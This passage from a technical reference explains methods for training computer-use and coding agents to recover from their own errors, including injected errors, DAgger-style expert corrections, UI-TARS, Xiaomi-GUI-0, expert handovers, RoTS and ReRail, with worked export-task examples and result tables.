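Wu, Kapur and colleagues suggest that a model's errors depend on their context. The generator inserted errors at random, while a model goes wrong where something in the problem misleads it, and it may be misled again when it checks its work. That would apply to an agent that mistakes Save As for the export command, though nobody has repeated the experiment with computer use. Ye and colleagues achieved large gains by inserting errors in maths problems, but only when they trained the whole model at length.

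### When to use injection, and how to check it

Injecting mistakes makes sense for a builder who has clean recordings but can't run the software, and whose agent mostly fails in ways that are visible immediately. For example, it suits an agent that keeps clicking a button that does nothing, because the inserted useless actions are examples of the same mistake and the screenshot after them is easy to get right. It also suits the period before live training, when the agent may be too weak to produce useful recoveries of its own.

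With live software, a builder could inject errors that stay hidden for longer. Hu and colleagues already change values partway through a workflow, for instance by moving a date by a week or leaving out a fee, but to test their automatic checks, not to make training data. About a third of nearly 18,000 such changes passed every check. For training, a builder could let a run continue with the wrong value until a later screen contradicts it, and start the repair there. The builder would have to discard changes that nothing contradicts, since they would teach the agent to announce errors without evidence.

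A builder can use the cut-off test to check whether training on injected errors transfers to the agent's own errors. The agent is given control just after each error, using some injected errors it hasn't trained on and some errors from its own failed runs, and the builder compares how many of each kind it detects and repairs. The builder should also test the version trained only on clean recordings, because the injected errors may simply be easier. If training on injected errors improves recovery from new injected errors but not from the agent's own, the agent has learned only the pattern used to create the injected errors.

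The results should also be split by type of error and by takeover depth. An agent trained on immediate fixes may recover well from a useless click but be no better than before at recovering after five steps in the wrong file. Injecting more mistakes with immediate fixes is unlikely to close that gap.

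## Having people or stronger models correct the agent's own errors

Injected errors only imitate the errors an agent makes in its own runs. A builder who can run the agent can collect its real errors and ask an expert, either a person or a stronger model, what the agent should have done. The basic method is DAgger, which Ross and colleagues proposed to address compounding errors.

### DAgger step by step

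1. Train a first agent on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the agent attempt tasks. In early rounds the expert may choose some of the actions, so that the runs get further.
3. At every state the runs reach, ask the expert for the right action and record the answer, whether or not anyone carries it out.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and retrain the agent on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the version that does best on new tasks.

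Suppose the agent fails the export task in five steps. The last column shows what an expert might answer at each one.

| Step | Screen | Agent's action | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spreadsheet | Open the File menu | Open the File menu |
| 2 | File menu open | Choose Save As | Choose Export as PDF |
| 3 | Save As window | Type "March" | Click Cancel |
| 4 | Save As window, name "March" | Click Save | Click Cancel |
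| 5 | Spreadsheet, second copy saved | End the task | Open the File menu |

DAgger trains on all five answers. The agent learns how to leave the Save As window and that the task is unfinished at step 5, without being trained to choose Save As and without the expert having to make a mistake.

With enough rounds and data, at least one of the trained agents satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

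Here ε is the error rate of the best policy the model could have learned, averaged over the states the runs reached. As before, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

The bound is only useful if errors are recoverable. With ε = 0.02, T = 50 and u = 2, the extra cost is at most two steps plus the constant, compared with 50 steps under the quadratic bound. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound becomes quadratic again. The expert's answers must also be predictable from the model's input. If the expert relies on something that is no longer in the agent's history, ε stays high no matter how many answers the builder collects.

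### UI-TARS: correct the error and write the next step

Correcting an agent at every step is a lot of work for a person. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to two corrections per error. The agent ran on hundreds of virtual computers, and annotators found a wrong step in a run. They then wrote the thought and action that should have replaced it, and the thought and action that should come next if the wrong step had already happened.

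In one of their examples, the agent means to bookmark a web page but clicks the close button. The next step should reopen the page so that the agent can try again. In the export task, the two answers would produce these pairs:

| Pair | History the agent reads | Rejected action | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Everything up to the open File menu | Choose Save As | Choose Export as PDF |
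| Post-reflection | The same, plus choosing Save As | Type "March" | Click Cancel |

The error-correction pair teaches the agent to avoid the mistake, while the post-reflection pair teaches it to acknowledge a mistake in its thought and then repair it.

Qin and colleagues first train on the preferred steps alone, masking the wrong ones. They then use both sides of each pair in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that makes a model favour one answer over another. It minimises the average of

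−log σ( β log [π(a′|s) / π₀(a′|s)] − β log [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)] )

where s is the history, a′ the preferred action and a the rejected one. The model in training is π, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the frozen copy.

Suppose the model initially gives Export a probability of 60% and Save As 30%. The loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 80% and 10%, the loss with β = 0.1 falls to about 0.63. Masking, by contrast, never directly penalises Save As.

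The loss depends only on the odds between the two actions, though. Probabilities of 40% for Export and 5% for Save As would give the same 0.63, with the remaining 55% going to actions nobody has compared. This is a reason to keep training on the correct actions as well.

Qin and colleagues report that the DPO stage improved results most on OSWorld. Their largest model completed 22.7% of the benchmark's tasks within 15 steps and 24.6% within 50, a strong result in early 2025. The stage used both kinds of pair, so the scores don't show how much the agent learned from the post-reflection answers.

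### Xiaomi-GUI-0: correct only the first key error

*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* describes a phone agent whose annotators replay each failed run, find the first key error, and supply the right action with a short reason. They correct only that error, on the grounds that later errors mostly follow from it. In the export example, the mistake was opening the Save As window, and typing "March" and clicking Save were sensible once it was open.

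This answer corresponds to UI-TARS's error-correction pair, so by itself it teaches the agent to avoid the error but not to recover from it. A stronger model demonstrates recovery. It scores each step while the agent works, takes over if the scores stay low for several steps, and returns control to the agent after a limited number of steps. The developers keep the agent's errors, the stronger model's explanation and its recovery steps in one trajectory.

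Because the takeover is short, the agent takes most of the steps itself and still reaches the states it would reach in use. But a model that scores steps as they happen may give a high score to an error that looks fine at the time, so the takeover happens late or not at all.

Xiaomi-GUI-0 completes 78.9% of the tasks in AndroidWorld and 72.0% of those in RealMobile, the developers' own benchmark of 100 tasks on physical phones. These scores also reflect a large amount of other data and two stages of reinforcement learning.

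*GUI-Reflection* gives a cleaner comparison for phone agents. Injected examples raised completion of the harder tasks by 9 points, and teaching the agent to correct its own errors during live training then added another 11. Corrections of the agent's own errors therefore helped at least as much as the injected examples, even though they came second.

### Handing the run to a stronger model

A model can provide corrections far more often than a person can. Lauffer and colleagues use this to train coding agents with "on-policy expert corrections". The weaker student model starts the task, and a stronger expert model takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and continues to the end. The software rewrites the history in the expert's format but doesn't indicate that another model wrote it.

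Lauffer and colleagues keep only runs whose final code passes the project's tests. They mask the student's part of each run, so training uses only the expert's actions. They discard the run if the student finishes before the handover.

The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified for a student with 32 billion parameters and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert.

| Additional training data | Issues resolved |
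|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 runs by the expert alone | 36.0% |
| 961 handovers and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 handovers and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| Handovers and expert runs, student's part not masked | 31.8% |

Replacing about a third of the expert runs with handovers added four percentage points, or 20 issues out of 500. Early experiments also suggested that mixing the two kinds of run worked better than using either alone.

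The last row is strong evidence for masking the student's actions. Training on them as well removed almost all of the benefit, although every run ended in working code. Masking made no difference for the smaller 7-billion-parameter student. The mask covers all of the student's actions, right or wrong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on mistakes.

The timing of the handover made little difference. With equal amounts of data, a model trained on handovers in the first seven turns resolved 31.0% of issues, and one trained on handovers after turn 15 resolved 32.6%. The difference is only eight issues, but it is in the direction expected from covariate shift, since later handovers begin in states further from those the expert would reach alone.

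DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to this method, because once the expert takes over, the states are no longer those the student would reach. But the method does give the builder a finished run to check.

Lauffer and colleagues suggest that human experts could take over in the same way. For computer use, that would combine the two kinds of data this reference has compared so far. A person would start from the agent's half-finished work, including planning errors that people seldom make themselves, and record a real repair. The person would first have to work out what the agent had done, which could easily take longer than the repair.

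### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

Li and colleagues follow DAgger more closely. At each turn of a coding task, they randomly choose whether the student or the teacher acts, choosing the teacher less often with each round. The teacher produces a response at every turn, even when the student acts, and the student trains on all of these responses.

They compared this with a handover version and three common training methods. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts a task several times and learns from the attempts that score above the group's average. In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone and the teacher grades each word it writes. In every method with a teacher, the teacher is a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion parameters.

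| Training | 4B student, issues resolved | 8B student, issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Handover partway | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The test used SWE-bench Verified, excluding 34 issues that would not run. Mixing beat the best of the three common methods by 3.9 percentage points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger, or about 17 or 18 more issues solved in each case.

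Li and colleagues also measured how far the student's word-by-word probabilities were from the teacher's in states the student had reached on its own. When the student trained on the teacher's clean runs, the gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With mixing, it stayed near 0.10. As the theory predicts, the student trained on clean runs began to drift from its teacher in the states those runs leave out.

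### When the error shows late

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, doubt that DAgger applies directly to language-model agents that use several tools. Li and colleagues' results suggest that it can, at least in coding. A more serious objection is that some errors become visible only later. If the agent types a price of 51 instead of 15, an expert who responds one step at a time may approve the entry and the next nine steps because nothing looks wrong yet.

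Step-by-step answers still partly work in this case. Once the total disagrees with the invoice, the expert will answer "go back and check the prices", which is the repair the agent needs to learn. But the builder doesn't get a correction at the original entry. If the run ends before the error shows, the builder gets neither, and Hu and colleagues found that most errors in their failed runs became evident only at the last step or not at all.

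The solution is for the expert to correct the agent after seeing the whole run. Lyu and colleagues do this with agents that solve maths problems and search for facts. The student agent finishes a task, and if the answer is wrong, a teacher reads the entire run and replaces the earliest wrong step. The student continues from there, and the teacher corrects it again if it makes another mistake. Most tasks that needed help needed only one correction.

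Hindsight can also lead experts to give bad corrections. An expert may use it to find the wrong step, but the replacement has to make sense given what the agent had seen by that point. For example, "Enter 15" is a fair correction if the invoice is in the agent's history, but otherwise the correction should be to open the invoice.

Lyu and colleagues' method also removes the error from the run before the student continues, so the student's history contains no wrong steps and it isn't trained to repair them. When an error only becomes visible later, a builder should collect both the correct action at the step that caused it and the recovery action at the first screen that reveals it. UI-TARS's annotators write the recovery action for the step right after the error, which is too early if the error isn't visible yet.

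Lyu and colleagues prove that the number of extra mistakes the student makes grows at most linearly with the length of the task. However, they count only the steps at which the student acts wrongly, so an early mistake that spoils a file counts no more than a harmless one. This amounts to assuming that u = 1 in DAgger's bound. They also say that the result depends on its assumptions.

### RoTS: search for weak points, then retry with advice

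Waiting for an agent to fail is slow if it fails in only a few places. Bu and colleagues designed RoTS to look for those places. (An earlier section compared training on RoTS data with training on AgentNet's.) They run the agent on a task several times and merge the runs into a tree, where runs that begin with the same actions share a path until they diverge. A model then judges which runs succeeded, and the search extends both the successful and the failed runs.

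On successful runs, it looks for screens where the agent nearly went wrong. At each screen the agent proposes several actions, and a critic judges them. The search gives the screen a score of

(1 − r) + c √( ln(Vₚ + 1) / (V + 1) )

where r is the share of proposals the critic approves. V is the number of times the search has already branched from this screen, Vₚ is the same count for the screen before it, and c sets how much the search favours neglected screens. Suppose the agent proposes Save As in three of eight tries at the open File menu, and always types "March" correctly in the Export window. The first term is 0.375 at the menu and 0 in the window, so the search returns to the menu first. It replays the run to that point and lets the agent carry on, which sooner or later produces a new failure.

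When a run fails, another model compares it with neighbouring runs in the tree to locate likely errors. If a neighbouring run exported the file through Export as PDF, the advice for recovering might be to cancel and use that command. The software replays the failed run up to the error, and a model tries to recover using the advice. Critics then remove bad steps from all the runs, leaving the rest for training. The training examples contain the task, history, screen and action, but not the advice.

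RoTS-7B, the model trained on these steps, finished more of the takeovers in GUI-RobustEval than OpenCUA-7B. It completed 43.5% of the tasks at depth 0, compared with 40.7% for OpenCUA-7B, and 26.7% at depth 5, compared with 19.0%. The lead is wider at depth 5, where a model has more damage to find and repair.

### ReRail: give hints, then remove them

Hu and colleagues built their training set with ReRail, which uses tasks whose correct intermediate values are known in advance. Software gets those values by carrying out each task directly on the databases and files and recording every value it produces. When an agent fails, ReRail compares the run with this record to find the root cause. It then replays the run to the same six depths as in CUA-Recovery-Test.

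From there, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model Hu and colleagues want to train, tries to finish the task with a hint. At first, the hint identifies only the wrong step. If eight attempts fail, the next hint adds the observation that contradicts that step, and after eight more failures the hint also lists the affected data. If the model still fails, a stronger teacher gets one attempt. ReRail keeps the first continuation that passes the task's final check and discards the hint.

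The training loss is

−log P(r | l, H)

averaged over the examples, where l is the instruction, H the history with the error in it, and r the successful continuation. The model therefore learns to find the problem without the help it had when it wrote the example. Hu and colleagues also delete any information in the continuation that could only have come from the hint. Otherwise, the model might learn to announce that row 14 is wrong before it has looked at row 14.

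This produced 8,577 recoveries from 377 tasks. The teacher made 3,350 attempts, so the model itself produced at least 5,227 of the recoveries, or 61%. A model that seldom recovers unaided can evidently produce most of its own training data if someone tells it where to look.

### Recoveries compared with the same amount of success

An agent might improve just from more practice in the same applications, so Hu and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on the same number of tokens from successful runs of the same workflows. In the table, the first three result columns come from takeovers of the original model's failures, averaged over the six depths. The last two show the share of tasks completed in at least one of three runs from a clean start.

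| Training data | Errors noticed | Partial credit | Completed after takeover | MyPCBench | Odysseys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on successful runs raised awareness by 3.7 points, while training on recoveries raised it by 15.3. Extra training alone can't explain most of the larger gain. This is the most direct evidence that computer-use agents learn something from recoveries that they don't learn from successful runs.

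The clean-start results are more surprising. Recoveries raised completion on MyPCBench by 15.3 points, more than three times as much as successful runs did. MyPCBench resembles the training tasks, but recoveries also helped more than successful runs on Odysseys, which uses live websites outside the training environment. These gains make it unlikely that the model merely learned to report errors everywhere, since needless repairs would hurt it on tasks where nothing has gone wrong yet.

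Recoveries start where agents had failed, so they may spend more of their tokens on difficult decisions than successful runs do, and the control doesn't account for this. A control made of successful continuations from those same places, with the error removed, would separate practice at hard steps from practice at repair. The recoveries also come from agents and a hinted model, so the result doesn't show that human mistakes would work as well.

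Complete recovery was still rare after training. The model finished 1.9% of the takeovers, and none at depths of 20 or more. On the failures of Kimi-K3, a much stronger agent, the model completed 16.6% of the tasks at depth 0, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself. At depth 20, it completed 15.2%, compared with 23.1% for Kimi-K3.

### What the corrections cost

For a failed run of 60 steps, DAgger needs 60 answers, UI-TARS two and Xiaomi-GUI-0 one. The labour differs less than these counts do, because in every case someone has to watch the run and find the error. After that, writing the step that should follow the error takes little extra time. A builder who pays people to locate errors should therefore ask them for both of the UI-TARS answers.

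Models are much cheaper than people. Hu and colleagues spent an estimated $4,720 on the teacher's attempts, or about 55 cents for each recovery in the final set. This estimate excludes the cost of building tasks with known values and the computing time for the model's own attempts, which could number 24 from a single starting state. In Lyu and colleagues' method, a correction used an average of about 800 tokens for a maths task and 1,260 for a search task. Those runs are text-only and much shorter than an office workflow with screenshots.

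### Live accounts and actions that can't be undone

DAgger lets the agent carry out its mistakes. On a real account, the expert might watch the agent email the wrong file to a customer and only afterward record that it should have attached a different one.

ReRail avoids this by using a simulated computer whose bank, airline and email applications don't affect real people. RoTS uses virtual machines that software can reset. Both also depend on replay, which needs a computer that returns to the same state every time.

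Xiaomi-GUI-0, however, mainly uses physical phones and logged-in accounts because many commercial apps refuse to run in emulators. Captchas, expired logins and payment checks are also hard to reproduce in a sandbox. The project collected about 5,000 examples of such interruptions and teaches the agent to return control to the user when a person has to act. In its benchmark, runs that involve a payment stop at the final confirmation page.

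A builder can apply the same rule during data collection by holding every irreversible action until an expert approves it. When the expert refuses, the builder gets an error-correction pair without the damage, because the action is never carried out. The data then lacks the screen that would have followed the error, but this matters little for sending an email or completing a payment, where u is large and avoiding the error is far more important than responding to it.

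### When the expert is wrong

Corrections can also be wrong, and most of these methods check them by their results. Lyu and colleagues keep a correction only if the student goes on to solve the task. Lauffer and colleagues run the project's tests, and ReRail applies its final check. With these checks, the expert's limits mainly result in missing data. In Lauffer and colleagues' work, handovers led to solutions for 62.3% of the first set of problems but only 12% of a harder set, so the hardest problems contributed few examples.

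A run can pass the check and still contain poor work. When Lauffer and colleagues stopped filtering out repetitive runs, all of which had passed the tests, the larger student's score fell from 40.0% to 36.4%. On a smaller test set, the 7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% it had scored before training. The filter had removed fewer than one run in ten. The tests with altered values showed that ReRail's checks also have gaps.

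This kind of check misses answers that nobody carries out. In turn-by-turn mixing, the teacher answers at every turn, but on the student's turns the software executes the student's action instead. UI-TARS's annotators also write down a better step without necessarily seeing its result. A builder can test a sample of these answers by replaying the run up to that point, carrying out the answer and looking at the next screen.

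### Reinforcement learning as the alternative

Reinforcement learning also trains the agent on the states it reaches itself, and it doesn't need an expert. But a single reward at the end of a long run gives little information about which step was wrong, and an agent that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

In Li and colleagues' coding experiments, GRPO improved the two students by half a point or less. The comparison is unfair because GRPO used only 293 training tasks, chosen for moderate difficulty, while the other methods used 2,338. Lyu and colleagues test GRPO more favourably by first training the student to imitate a teacher. The table shows the average score of a 7-billion-parameter student on eight sets of maths and factual questions.

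| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's full runs | 43.0 |
| Imitating corrected runs | 46.1 |
| Imitating full runs, then GRPO | 48.2 |
| Imitating corrected runs, then reinforcement learning from just before the error | 52.3 |

Here GRPO did better than corrections alone, but it did worse on a second group of tasks that required long searches, scoring 22.2 compared with 25.4 for corrected runs. Combining the two methods gave the best results on both groups, slightly exceeding the 72-billion-parameter teacher's averages of 51.1 and 27.3.

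The combination works partly because the corrections identify where the student should practise. Each attempt starts with the correct steps before the student's old error already done, so less of the task remains. The student earns a reward for solving the task, a smaller one for matching the teacher's correction, and a very small one for doing something different from the original error. When Lyu and colleagues started the attempts from the beginning of the task, the average fell from 52.3 to 48.4.

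### When to start collecting corrections

Corrections help little while the agent still fails in its first few steps, because the expert keeps labeling the same early confusion. After about 3,000 training samples, Li and colleagues' smaller student scored 13% on a 100-issue test with on-policy distillation, where the student acts alone, and 20% when the teacher's turns were mixed in. Lyu and colleagues also have the teacher demonstrate a fifth of their tasks in full before the student attempts anything.

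For computer use, human recordings can do this first job by teaching the agent to get through ordinary tasks. After that, its failures become informative. Lauffer and colleagues got their best results from a mixture, which suggests that it may help to keep some recordings in later training.

Corrections also go out of date as the agent improves, because it stops making the errors that the early ones address. Lauffer and colleagues suggest collecting new runs between rounds of training for that reason. Several small rounds of corrections are therefore better than one large one, with a new count of the root causes of the agent's errors before each. If the agent has stopped opening the Save As window but now exports the wrong sheet, the next round should collect corrections for the export error.
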